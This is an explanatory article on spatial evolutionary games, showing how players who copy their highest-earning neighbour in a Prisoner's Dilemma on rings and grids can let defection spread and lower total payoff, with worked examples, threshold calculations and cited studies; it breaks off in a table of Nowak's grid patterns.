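# Copying the most successful neighbour in spatial games, and when it causes a tragedy of the commons

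## Games played with neighbours, and the rule of copying the best

A spatial game is a mathematical model in which players hold fixed places on a grid or network, play a simple game with the players nearest to them, and then revise how they play. Spatial games belong to evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that biologists, economists and physicists use to study how more successful behaviours spread. Research on spatial games began to grow rapidly in 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May published a model in which players who give up some of their own payoff to help their neighbours could survive among players who take the help and give none.

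The outcome depends heavily on how players revise their strategies. In Nowak and May's model, they look at their neighbours and copy whoever earned most. Pereira and Martinez (2009), in *Pavlovian Prisoner's Dilemma in one-dimensional cellular automata*, report that even when players copy the highest earners, the population can end up with most players taking help and giving none.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

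The game that the neighbours play is usually the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher framed it in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story, in which the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Without the story, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and neither knows the other's choice. If both cooperate, each earns R, the reward. If both defect, each earns P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector earns T, the temptation, and the cooperator earns S, the "sucker's" payoff. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

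T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

Pereira, Martinez and Espíndola (2007), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, explain that the ordering of the four payoffs creates the dilemma, and that the other inequality ensures two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

*Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 as its example, and these values satisfy both conditions.

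| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A earns 3, B earns 3 (sum 6) | A earns 0, B earns 5 (sum 5) |
| **A defects** | A earns 5, B earns 0 (sum 5) | A earns 1, B earns 1 (sum 2) |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs, so two players who each reason correctly end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing action alone. Szabó and Fáth point out in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that a Nash equilibrium need not be efficient for the players taken together, and this one is not.

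Enlarging the population does not help cooperators if players meet at random. In a well-mixed population, every player interacts with every other, or is equally likely to meet any other. Defectors and cooperators then face the same mixture of partners, so defectors always earn more. If the action with the higher payoff spreads, defectors take over from any starting mixture that contains some of them. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) note in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* that the average payoff ends up lower than if everyone had cooperated. When players have fixed positions, their payoffs depend on their neighbours, so a cooperator can earn more by having neighbours who cooperate more than the population average.

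### Players on a ring and on a grid

The simplest arrangement is a ring, a line of players whose two ends join. Each player plays with its z nearest neighbours, half on each side, so it has one neighbour on each side when z = 2 and four when z = 8. Pereira and colleagues used a ring of 1,000 players, partly because z can take many values on a ring and partly because the whole history of a run fits in one two-dimensional picture.

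On a square grid, each player has either four neighbours (above, below, left and right), called the von Neumann neighbourhood, or eight, called the Moore neighbourhood, which includes the diagonals. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that everyone has the same number of neighbours. The grid in the textbook chapter *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* doesn't join them, so a player on a side has five neighbours and a player in a corner has three.

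Some authors add self-interaction, an extra game each round in which each player plays against its own action. It gives a cooperator an extra R and a defector an extra P, so it favours cooperators. Nowak and May defended it by arguing that a single cell might contain a family of animals or several molecules, which interact with each other as well as with the cells around them. Notation varies between papers. Pereira and colleagues treat any odd z as including the player itself, so z = 9 means eight neighbours plus the player, whereas Szabó and Fáth use z for the neighbours alone and mention self-interaction separately.

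A player uses the same action with all its neighbours and adds up what it earns. If c of its z neighbours cooperate, then, leaving self-interaction aside,

- a cooperator earns cR + (z − c)S;
- a defector earns cT + (z − c)P.

In Nowak and May's model, every cell of a square grid holds one player. The modeller chooses the proportion of cooperators to defectors and places them at random. In each round, every player plays once with each neighbour. Then all the players update at the same time, each copying the action of the highest earner in its neighbourhood. Players have no memory of earlier rounds, and they cannot cooperate with one neighbour while defecting on another.

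Nowak and May set R = 1 and P = S = 0, so the only payoff left to vary is T, which lies between 1 and 2 (they write it as b). A player with c cooperating neighbours earns c if it cooperates and Tc if it defects. At T = 1.5, for example, a cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns 6, and so does a defector with four.

This game is usually called the "weak" Prisoner's Dilemma because P equals S, whereas a strict Prisoner's Dilemma requires P to exceed S. Against a defector, a player therefore gets the same payoff from either action. Szabó and Fáth report that this simplification matters little, since the spatial game keeps the same qualitative behaviour when S is slightly below zero.

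This model is a cellular automaton, an array of cells that are each in one of a few states, here C and D, and that all change together in discrete steps according to a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. What a player does next depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend in turn on the neighbours' own neighbours. With z = 8 on a square grid, a cell's next state therefore depends on the 25 cells in the five-by-five block centred on it. On a ring with z = 8, it depends on 17 cells. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, remarks that the rule looks complicated as an automaton and simple as a game. After the random start, nothing happens by chance, and a finite grid has only finitely many patterns, so every run must eventually freeze or enter a cycle, although Nowak warns that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

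### The copy-the-best rule

Under the copy-the-best rule, each player compares their own payoff with every neighbour's after each round. If any neighbour earned more, the player adopts the action of the neighbour who earned the most. Otherwise, the player keeps their current action.

Authors differ on how to handle ties. In the models of Roca and colleagues and of Pereira and colleagues, a player switches only if a neighbour earned strictly more than it did. In *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the player picks at random among all those with the highest payoff, including itself if it is one of them. The tie rule hardly ever matters in Nowak and May's model, because a cooperator earns a whole number and a defector earns T times a whole number. The two can tie for the highest payoff only if T is a ratio of small whole numbers, such as 3/2 or 8/5. At any other value of T, players who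 tie for the highest payoff all use the same action, so copying any of them gives the same result.

In a small example, a long run of cooperators meets a long run of defectors on a ring with z = 4 and T = 1.4. The players on each side are numbered outwards from the border, so C1 and D1 stand next to each other.

| Player | C3 | C2 | C1 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
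| Payoff | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

C1 earned less than the defector beside it, but it keeps cooperating because it can also see C3, two places away, who earned 4. D1 earned 2.8 and can see C2, who earned 3, so D1 becomes a cooperator. D2 earned 1.4, less than its cooperating neighbour C1, but it keeps defecting because its highest-earning neighbour was D1, with 2.8. D2 therefore copies D1's defection in the same step that D1 switches to cooperation. If T had been 1.6, D1 would have earned 3.2, more than anyone it could see, and no player would have changed strategy.

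*Promotion of cooperation on networks?* (2009) calls the rule both "unconditional imitation" and "imitate-the-best", Roca and colleagues also use "follow the best", and Pereira and Martinez call it the Darwinian Evolutionary Strategy. "Unconditional" is slightly awkward, since the rule applies only when a neighbour has earned more than the player. When that happens, the player always copies the neighbour with the highest payoff, whereas under many other imitation rules a higher payoff makes copying possible or more likely without guaranteeing it.

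The model can be read biologically, as the word "Darwinian" suggests, or socially. In the biological reading, payoff stands for reproductive success. After each round a cell either stays with its owner or passes to the offspring of the most successful neighbour, without anyone making a decision. In the social reading, payoff is income or satisfaction, and a person who sees a neighbour prosper starts to do what the neighbour does. Doebeli and Hauert allow either reading because the mathematics is the same. In both cases, the action of the most successful neighbour replaces the player's own. The players could be called greedy only in the social reading. A microbe whose descendants fill the next patch is neither greedy nor mistaken, even if the population suffers as a result.

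Copying the best neighbour is attractive as a model of learning because it requires little information. A player needs to see what its neighbours did and what they earned, but it does not need to know the payoff table. Szabó and Fáth contrast this with best response, in which a player works out which action would earn it most if its neighbours repeated their last ones. For that, it must know both what its neighbours are doing and what each of its own options would yield. A player can manage with even less information than copying requires by judging its own payoff against a fixed standard, as under the aspiration rule. Still, a rule that requires little information is not necessarily realistic. Szabó and Fáth say that no general law of nature dictates any of these rules, and that the right choice depends on the problem. Roca and colleagues go further and argue that such details can change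 the results qualitatively.

Under both readings, a player can only switch to an action that a neighbour already uses. If the last cooperator disappears, the remaining players will therefore keep defecting forever, however little they earn.

### Total payoff and the tragedy of the commons

Total payoff, the sum of all players' payoffs in a round, measures how well a population is doing. It is easiest to calculate pair by pair. Two neighbours who both cooperate add 2R to the total, two who both defect add 2P, and a mixed pair adds T + S. The conditions of the Prisoner's Dilemma make 2R the largest of the three, so the total is highest when everyone cooperates. For N players with z neighbours each, the total is NzR if everyone cooperates and NzP if everyone defects. In Nowak and May's model, without self-interaction, these totals are Nz and zero.

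Between the extremes, the number of cooperators does not settle the matter by itself. With Nowak and May's payoffs,

total payoff = z × (number of cooperators) + (T − 1) × (number of mixed pairs).

Twenty cooperators scattered among defectors therefore produce a higher total than twenty in one clump, though the scattered cooperators earn less and the defectors around them earn more. Papers on spatial games still mostly report the proportion of cooperators. In this model that proportion is a fair first guide to the total, since turning any one defector into a cooperator, with everyone else unchanged, always raises the total. It can mislead badly when cooperation depends on rewards and punishments, which take resources to provide. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) finds that these can raise the level of cooperation while social welfare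 falls. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) argues that research on cooperation often overlooks welfare.

A tragedy of the commons occurs when people each pursue their own gain and all end up worse off than if everyone had shown restraint. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds of its sale, worth nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from the extra grazing, because all the herdsmen share it. With ten herdsmen, that fraction would be a tenth, leaving the owner about 0.9 ahead. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. Hardin's later encyclopedia article for Econlib, also titled *The Tragedy of the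 Commons*, narrows the claim to say that an *unmanaged* commons ends in ruin when wealth is limited and wants are unlimited.

Writers on games and evolution use Hardin's phrase for two different things. One is the depletion of a shared stock, such as a pasture. Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007) use this sense in *The tragedy of the commons in evolutionary biology*, where they describe self-interested individuals who destroy the resource they all depend on. The other is a population of defectors who would all earn more as cooperators. Pereira and colleagues apply the phrase to clusters of defectors on their ring, who earn little because they have mostly each other to exploit. No resource runs out in this game and the payoff table never changes, so if the defectors all switched to cooperation, they would be prosperous again one round later. Herdsmen who began to cooperate after the grass had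 gone would not recover so quickly.

*Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018) models a shared pasture as a Prisoner's Dilemma between two herdsmen. If the land can bear L cattle before it collapses, a herdsman cooperates by keeping fewer than L/2 and defects by keeping as many as he likes. The model captures the herdsmen's incentives but leaves out the grass, which in reality shrinks as the herds grow and changes the payoffs of every later round. Dionisio (2006) likewise insists on separating consuming a common resource from failing to contribute to a common good, because they differ in rivalry, meaning whether one user's share leaves less for the rest.

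A tragedy in the full sense requires that *everyone* lose, so a fall in total payoff is not enough. With z = 8 and T = 1.5, a player earns 8 if the whole population cooperates, but a defector with six cooperating neighbours earns 9. A mixed population can therefore have a low total payoff while a few well-placed defectors, whom their neighbours copy, earn more than they would under universal cooperation.

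When every player follows the copy-the-best rule, everyone might end up earning less, even though no player ever switches to an action that has just earned less than its own.

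## How copying the highest earner lowers total payoff

Populations that copy the highest earner can settle into what Pereira and Martinez call the defective phase, in which most players defect. The argument that copying itself brings this about, and lowers total payoff, has four premises:

1. Near a border between cooperators and defectors, the highest earner is often a defector with many cooperating neighbours.
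2. A player who copies that defector takes over its action but not its position.
3. Every copier who switches to defection removes a cooperator on whom the high payoff depended.
4. No player counts what its own switch costs its neighbours.

If all these premises hold, defection spreads from the places where it yields the highest payoff, becomes less profitable as it spreads, and lowers total payoff. The premises do not all hold in every case, and a ring where each player has one neighbour on each side is small enough to check them by hand.

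### One defector on a ring

Suppose each player has z = 2 neighbours and the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, which satisfy both conditions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. At first everyone cooperates and earns 2R = 6. Then one player defects, by mistake or mutation. The defector earns 2T = 10, its two neighbours earn R + S = 3 each, and everyone else still earns 6.

Each of those two neighbours sees a defector who earned 10 on one side and a cooperator who earned 6 on the other, so both copy the defector. In the next round there are three defectors in a row. The middle one earns only 2P = 4, while the two at the ends earn T + P = 7. The cooperators next to the row earn 3, and each sees a defector who earned 7 and a cooperator who earned 6, so they defect too. The row keeps growing in this way, by one defector at each end every round.

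| Round | Original defector | 1 place away | 2 places away | 3 places away | 4 places away | Total payoff, 101 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 604 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 596 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 592 |

On a ring of 101 players, defection spreads to everyone after 50 revisions. Each player then earns 4 and the total is 404, down from 606 when all cooperated. Everyone keeps defecting, because no cooperator is left to copy.

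The first defector earns 10 once and 4 in every later round. After three rounds it has 18, the same as it would have earned by cooperating, and from the fourth round on it is behind. Nearly every other player's payoff follows the sequence 6, 3, 7, 4, 4 and so on, and the round at 7 does not make up for the round at 3. With these payoffs, the ring ends in a full tragedy of the commons, because every player, including the first defector, finishes worse off.

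### Whether the highest earner is a defector

If every player has z neighbours, a lone defector earns zT, which is more than any cooperator can earn, since a cooperator gets at most zR. So if all players update at once, every neighbour of the lone defector copies it, whatever the exact payoffs. It is harder to work out what the copiers earn once they have each other as neighbours.

Suppose P is 0.5 instead of 2. The first round still leaves three defectors in a row, but the two at the ends now earn T + P = 5.5. The cooperator beside each of them has a defecting neighbour who earns 5.5 and a cooperating neighbour who earns 6, so it copies the cooperator and keeps cooperating. Nobody changes after that, and the total on the ring of 101 settles at 594. Lowering P makes mutual defection much worse for the players in it, but the population ends far better off than when P was 2, because defectors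 next to other defectors no longer earn enough to be copied.

The general condition comes from the same comparison. Where a long row of defectors meets a long row of cooperators, the cooperator at the border earns R + S. It can see a defector who earned T + P and a cooperator who earned 2R. Its own payoff is never the highest of the three, because R exceeds S, so it switches to defection if

T + P > 2R.

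The defector at the border earns T + P, while its cooperating neighbour earns R + S. Since T > R and P > S, the defector has earned more and keeps defecting. Provided that players include their own payoff in the comparison, no defector on a ring with z = 2 ever switches to cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so the border either stays where it is or moves into the cooperators' territory.

If T + P exceeds 2R, every cooperator next to a defector switches in every round, whatever the starting pattern, so a single defector anywhere on the ring ends cooperation. If T + P is below 2R, cooperators survive in long enough rows. Three cooperators between two longer rows of defectors keep cooperating because the middle one earns 2R. A pair does not, because neither member has two cooperating neighbours. A lone defector converts the cooperator on each side and then stops spreading, and the whole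 pattern stops changing after at most two revisions.

With the textbook payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, T + P and 2R both equal 6. The cooperator at the border has a neighbour earning 6 on each side, so the outcome depends on how the modeller breaks ties.

With more neighbours the comparison has more terms but keeps its form. *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (2009) writes it as n₁R + n₂S against n₃T + n₄P, where n₁ and n₂ count the cooperator's cooperating and defecting neighbours, and n₃ and n₄ count the defector's. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026), which analyses the copy-the-best rule on a grid with z = 4, stresses that the two players generally have different numbers of cooperating neighbours. If the numbers were equal, the defector would always win. A cooperator can win only because cooperators tend to have more cooperating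 neighbours than defectors do, so the premise about the highest earner holds for some payoffs and fails for others. The values of T at which it starts or stops holding depend on z and on the shape of the border.

The inequality for the ring also appears on one grid. Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, report simulations by Lindgren and Nordahl with z = 4, R = 1 and S = 0, in which defectors took over when T + P exceeded 2. This is probably because a defector at the corner of a block has two cooperating and two defecting neighbours and so earns 2(T + P), while a cooperator can earn at most 4R.

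A similar collapse can occur even when players do not follow a fixed copying rule. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated agents that learn from their own payoffs which choices to make, including whether to copy the best nearby player. When defectors invaded a cluster of cooperators, they earned more than the cooperators they exploited, and the whole cluster quickly switched to defection.

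### The action and the position

The first two copiers on the ring copied a defector that had earned 10, but each then earned only 7. The defector had two cooperating neighbours when they copied it, while each copier had only one after switching to defection. So far, the premise is right that a copier adopts its neighbour's action but not its neighbour's position.

Later copiers do better than the premise allows. A cooperator at the border that copies a defector who earned 7 also takes over the defector's position, so it earns 7 in the next round. The defector it copied drops to 4 because it no longer has a cooperating neighbour. The ring has only two such positions, one at each end of the row, and a player can hold one for only one round before the next copier takes it.

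Each border cooperator also benefits individually from copying. One that refused would earn 3 again in the next round instead of 7. Defecting earns more in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the neighbours do, so players who used best response would defect too. They would all switch in the first revision, whereas copiers switch only when defection reaches them.

Under the copy-the-best rule, a player credits an action with a payoff that depends partly on position. This mistake can even protect cooperation. With P = 0.5, the border cooperator keeps cooperating because the cooperator behind it, which has two cooperating neighbours, earned 6. The border cooperator earns only 3 because it has one cooperating neighbour, and it could have earned 5.5 by defecting. Whether the mistake helps defectors or cooperators depends on which of them occupies the best position the player can see.

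Comparison with a milder form of copying supports this. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, studied players who each pick one neighbour at random and, if that neighbour earned more, copy it with a probability proportional to the difference. Under this rule, the border cooperator doesn't compare its two neighbours with each other. It may switch if it picks the defector, which earned 5.5 to its own 3, but copying the other cooperator changes nothing. The border defector earned more than the cooperator next to it, so it won't copy that cooperator.

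Cooper and colleagues proved that on a ring with z = 2, the Prisoner's Dilemma then ends in universal defection with a probability that approaches 1 as the ring grows. From a random start, the time this takes grows only logarithmically with the number of players. Their result covers the case P = 0.5, in which the copy-the-best rule stops defection from spreading beyond three players.

So cooperation can survive when players copy only the highest earner, even where it would collapse if they copied any higher earner. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1994) likewise found in *More Spatial Games* that cooperation can persist if the rule gives more weight to the most successful neighbours. If greed means attending only to the top payoff, these results count against blaming the collapse on greed, because more of it can be better for the population.

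### The loss to the neighbours

A cooperator who switches to defection changes its neighbours' payoffs as well as its own. With a cooperating neighbour, it gains T − R and the neighbour loses R − S. With a defecting neighbour, it gains P − S and the neighbour loses T − P. When T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, the gain is 2 and the loss is 3 in both cases. A player on the ring has two neighbours, so when it switches, it gains 4, they lose 6 between them, and the total payoff falls by 2.

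Under this rule, players never take those 6 points into account, so none of them will hold back for the sake of the total. But this is also true when P = 0.5 and defection stops spreading. Players' indifference to others' losses therefore doesn't determine whether defection spreads, which on this ring depends on how T + P compares with 2R.

Players could take some of the loss into account by copying successful groups instead of successful individuals. *When groups attract* (2026) considers this in a public goods game, where everyone is best off if all contribute but each player gains by holding back. Its introduction notes that group success and individual success are related but do not always coincide, and cites earlier theoretical work in which imitation based purely on group success promoted cooperation most. This makes sense in terms of the ring, because a group's payoff includes whatever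 its members take from one another, so a defector cannot make the group look successful just by exploiting the other members. Copying successful groups would still ignore losses to people outside the group.

The premise that defectors destroy the source of their own profit has good support. Nowak and Sigmund point out that a lone defector on a grid does well, becomes surrounded by defectors as a result, and so earns less. On the ring, the original defector's payoff falls from 10 to 4 after one revision. The destruction can be incomplete. With P = 0.5, the two end defectors each keep a cooperating neighbour and earn 5.5 in every later round, but they would earn 6 if everyone cooperated. In any frozen mixture on a ring with z = 2, every defector at a border earns less than under universal cooperation, because a border stays put only if T + P is below 2R. Defectors with more neighbours can avoid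 this loss, as well-placed ones do on Nowak and May's grid.

### From the number of cooperators to total payoff

A fall in cooperation differs from a fall in total payoff, and the difference can be calculated exactly. N_C is the number of cooperators, N_D is the number of defectors, and n_CD is the number of links between a cooperator and a defector.

A cooperator earns zR if all its neighbours cooperate, and R − S less for each neighbour who defects. A defector earns zP if all its neighbours defect, and T − P more for each neighbour who cooperates. Every mixed link therefore takes R − S from one player and gives T − P to another. Adding up over all players gives

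total payoff = z(R·N_C + P·N_D) + (T + S − R − P)·n_CD.

The total depends only on the number of cooperators when the last bracket is zero, that is, when T + S = R + P. Equivalently, T − R = P − S, so a player gains the same amount by defecting whether or not its partner cooperates. The payoffs 5, 3, 2 and 0 satisfy this condition, so the total in the table drops by exactly 2 for each new defector, wherever the defectors are.

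The game in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* also satisfies this condition, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The gap between cooperation and welfare in its simulations therefore comes entirely from the rewards and punishments and their cost. When only 0.7 of each unit an institution spent on rewards reached cooperators, welfare peaked at a reward that made only about half the population cooperate. When the institution instead punished defectors, taking 3 units from them for each unit it spent, welfare peaked at about 80% cooperation.

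When the bracket is not zero, the arrangement of the players also matters. Mixed links add to the total if T + S exceeds R + P, as it does in Nowak and May's model, and reduce it if T + S is smaller. In the second case, copying the highest earner can raise total payoff. Suppose T = 3.5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and cooperators and defectors alternate around a ring of ten players. Each of the ten links yields T + S = 3.5, so the total is 35. Each cooperator earns nothing and has neighbours who earn 7, so under the copy-the-best rule all ten players defect after one revision. Each link then yields 2P = 4, and the total rises to 40, which is still far short of the 60 that universal cooperation would bring.

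This can happen only if a cooperator and a defector together earn less than two defectors do. If T + S lies between 2P and 2R, any switch from cooperation to defection lowers the total, whatever the neighbours are doing. On a ring with z = 2, defectors never become cooperators, so under this condition the copy-the-best rule can never increase total payoff. On grids and on rings with more neighbours, defectors can become cooperators, so the condition doesn't guarantee that total payoff will rise or that it will fall.

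### When everyone is everyone's neighbour

By the same calculation, copying the highest earner also lowers total payoff in a fully connected population, where everyone plays with everyone and sees everyone's payoff. So the loss found on the ring can occur without local contact or a limited view of the population.

Suppose k of N players cooperate. A defector has k cooperating partners, and a cooperator has only k − 1, because it does not play against itself. The defector's payoff exceeds the cooperator's by

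(k − 1)(T − R) + (N − 1 − k)(P − S) + (T − S).

Every term in this sum is zero or positive, and the last is always positive, so defectors earn more whatever the mix of cooperators and defectors. Every cooperator can see a defector who earns more than any cooperator, so all the cooperators switch to defecting in the same revision. With payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0, one defector among a hundred cooperators earns 500 while each cooperator earns 297. In the next round everyone earns 200, whereas each would have earned 300 if all had cooperated.

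On a ring of the same size, this collapse took 50 revisions. With P = 0.5, the fully connected population still collapses in one revision, while the ring loses only two more cooperators. Cooper and colleagues proved that their milder copying rule also leads to universal defection in a fully connected Prisoner's Dilemma, but more gradually.

Local contact can therefore prevent a tragedy of the commons rather than cause it, by giving some cooperators more cooperating partners than any nearby defector has. In a fully connected population, no cooperator is inside a cluster, so cooperators looking for a higher earner to copy find only defectors.

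The number of mixed links in such a population is N_C × N_D, so the share of cooperators again determines the total payoff, but the relationship is curved. If R + P − (S + T) is negative, total payoff rises steeply with the first cooperators and more slowly with later ones. If it is positive and T + S is also below 2P, the first few cooperators lower the total, because they lose more than the defectors around them gain. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) uses the same combination of payoffs to work out when altruistic players make a population worse off.

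### Proofs for an endless line

The hand calculations above assume that all players revise at the same time and that each includes its own payoff in the comparison. Foxall and Lanchier (2017), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, proved related results without either assumption. Their players occupy an infinite line or grid and revise at random times, so no two revise at once. A player who revises ignores its own payoff and copies the neighbour who earned the most, tossing a coin if a cooperator and a defector tie for first place. At the start, each player cooperates with the same probability, independently of the others.

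For a Prisoner's Dilemma on a line with z = 2, they proved that:

- if 2R > T + P, both actions persist, and the line settles into a fixed pattern that contains infinitely many cooperators and infinitely many defectors;
- if T + P > 2R and 2P > R + S, defection wins, in the sense that the probability that any given player defects approaches 1.

These results cover both worked examples. With P = 2, defection wins because T + P = 7 exceeds 2R = 6 and 2P = 4 exceeds R + S = 3. With P = 0.5, both actions persist.

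The proof that cooperation and defection both persist relies on patterns that cannot change. If 2R > T + P, three cooperators in a row with two defectors on each side never stop cooperating, and a random start on an endless line contains infinitely many such patterns. With P = 0.5 and an even chance of cooperating at the start, these patterns guarantee only that at least one player in 128 ends up cooperating, though the real share could be much higher. A short ring could start without any such pattern.

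The condition 2P > R + S did not appear in the earlier derivation. It arises here because players ignore their own payoffs. A defector at the end of a row earns T + P, more than either of its neighbours, so under the usual copy-the-best rule it would keep defecting. In Foxall and Lanchier's model, it copies whichever neighbour earned more, the defector behind it (2P) or the cooperator in front (R + S). If 2P is larger, it stays a defector, so a row of three or more defectors never shrinks, while the cooperators at its ends switch whenever they revise. If R + S is larger, it becomes a cooperator even though it earned more than either neighbour.

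A lone defector among cooperators earns 2T, the highest payoff in the game. But it can copy only its neighbours, and both cooperate, so it switches to cooperation if it revises before they do. Each of these three players is equally likely to revise first, so at the payoffs 5, 3, 2 and 0, defection disappears with probability one third. With probability two thirds, a neighbour copies the defector first. The two defectors then see each other earning 7, so neither switches back, and defection spreads through the ring. If players also count their own payoff in the comparison, the lone defector never switches and defection always spreads.

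When players ignore their own payoff, the outcome is also unproven for games in which T + P > 2R but 2P < R + S. Setting P = 1.2 in the example gives such a game. Cooperators and defectors at the border then switch actions at equal rates, so the border moves back and forth at random. A row of defectors surrounded by cooperators can shrink to two players but no further. Foxall and Lanchier's conjecture for the same case with the two actions exchanged implies that defection wins here as well, but they could not prove it. If players do count their own payoff and all update at once, T + P > 2R is enough for defection to win.

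Foxall and Lanchier compared their model on a line with a well-mixed version, in which defectors win every Prisoner's Dilemma, and concluded that space favours cooperation. Their theorem for grids of any dimension does not cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the evidence for grids comes mainly from simulations.

### A higher average payoff can still lose

*More Spatial Games* reports that when players copy successful neighbours, the strategy with the higher average payoff can steadily head for extinction, because the outcome depends on "local relative payoffs". Nowak and Sigmund explain that only payoffs at the border between cooperators and defectors affect the result. The high payoffs of cooperators deep inside a cluster and the low payoffs of defectors surrounded by defectors have no effect.

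In the ring of 101 players with P = 2, for example, when defection has reached 21 players, 19 of them earn 4 and two earn 7, an average of about 4.3. Of the 80 cooperators, 78 earn 6 and two earn 3, an average of about 5.9. Cooperators have had the higher average since the number of defectors reached five, and they keep it until only two cooperators remain. Throughout this time they lose two players per round, because players change their action only at the two borders, where a defector earns 7 and no cooperator in view earns more than 6.

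The average payoff is higher when the players cooperate, but no player on the ring sees the two averages. A cooperator in the interior sees only other cooperators, so it has no other strategy to copy. A cooperator at the border sees one defector, just when that defector is earning the most it ever will in the row.

*More Spatial Games* also found that when players have fixed neighbours, two strategies can coexist indefinitely even if one earns more on average. In a well-mixed population, the better one would normally spread. With P = 0.5, the ring freezes with three defectors who average 4 and 98 cooperators who average about 5.9. The defectors never switch, because the two at the ends earn more than the cooperators beside them, and the middle one's only neighbours are those two.

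## When cooperators survive copying on grids and rings

On a ring with z = 2, a defector who copies the highest earner never becomes a cooperator, so a cluster of cooperators can keep its size but cannot grow. On grids, and on rings with more neighbours, a defector at the border may see a cooperator who earned more than any defector in view. The defector then becomes a cooperator, so copying the highest earner can reverse the spread of defection as well as cause it.

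Most work on this reversal uses Nowak and May's payoffs. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earns one point and a defector earns T points, with T between 1 and 2.

### How clusters protect cooperators

Suppose cooperators fill one side of a square grid with z = 8, defectors fill the other, and the border between them is straight. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours, two beside it and three behind, so it earns 5. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. Every cooperator one row further back from the border has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8.

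A border cooperator has cooperating neighbours behind it that earned 8, so it would defect only if 3T were more than 8, which is impossible when T is below 2. A border defector's only cooperating neighbours are at the border and earned 5, so it switches to cooperation if 3T is less than 5, or T is below 5/3. Below that value, the border moves into the defectors' territory by one row per round, and above it the border stays where it is.

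*The topological issues of cooperation* (2011) explains the survival of clusters this way, and adds that copying the inner cooperators may make the cluster expand. But a cluster expands only if its border cooperators earn more than the border defectors, whereas it survives if its inner cooperators do.

The smallest block on this grid that contains a cooperator with only cooperating neighbours is a square of nine. In *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, Segovia-Martin (2026) calculates the payoffs when defectors surround this square: the centre earns 8, the four side cooperators earn 5, the four corner cooperators earn 3, and the most successful defector outside earns 3T. The corner cooperators earn less than that defector, but they keep cooperating because they copy the centre, which is also their neighbour. A square of four has no centre. Each member earns 3 and the defectors along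 its sides earn 2T, so the whole square defects in one round if T is above 3/2.

A cooperator and its eight neighbours form a square on a grid, but a protected cluster need not be compact. Segovia-Martin also simulated random networks in which every player has eight neighbours but those neighbours are rarely connected to each other. At high T, the clusters that survived there were mostly stars, each consisting of one cooperator and its eight neighbours. The outer members may earn only 1 each, but they can all see the hub, which earns 8.

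### The threshold temptations

Durán and Mulet, in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, derive the values of T at which such comparisons change. They take a cooperator with n defecting neighbours, who earns z − n, and a defector with m fewer cooperating neighbours than that, who earns T(z − n − m). The two earn the same when

T_c = (z − n)/(z − n − m).

Since T is above 1, m must be at least 1, and since T is below 2, m must be less than half of z − n. At the straight border, for example, cooperators have n = 3 defecting neighbours and defectors have m = 2 fewer cooperating neighbours than cooperators do, so the threshold is 5/3.

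For z = 8, the formula gives ten different values:

8/7, 7/6, 6/5, 5/4, 4/3, 7/5, 3/2, 8/5, 5/3 and 7/4.

Changing T between two neighbouring thresholds alters the payoffs but not their order, so the same start leads to the same sequence of patterns at T = 1.61 and at T = 1.66. Crossing a threshold changes the outcome only if someone has to choose between two players whose payoffs change order there. With z = 2 the formula gives no thresholds. This agrees with the condition for defection to spread on that ring, T + P > 2R, which with these payoffs requires T > 2.

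Self-interaction gives every cooperator one extra point and defectors nothing, since P = 0. This adds 9/8, 9/7 and 9/5 to the list of thresholds. Nowak includes 9/5 among the thresholds for eight neighbours without self-interaction, but this looks like a slip, because no cooperator can earn 9 in that case.

### Order and chaos on Nowak and May's grid

Nowak uses two small starting patterns to explain what happens on a grid with z = 8 and no self-interaction.

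| T | One defector among cooperators | A square of nine cooperators among defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | becomes 9 defectors, then 1 again, and repeats | grows in every direction |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | becomes 9, then 5, then 1, and repeats | grows in every direction |
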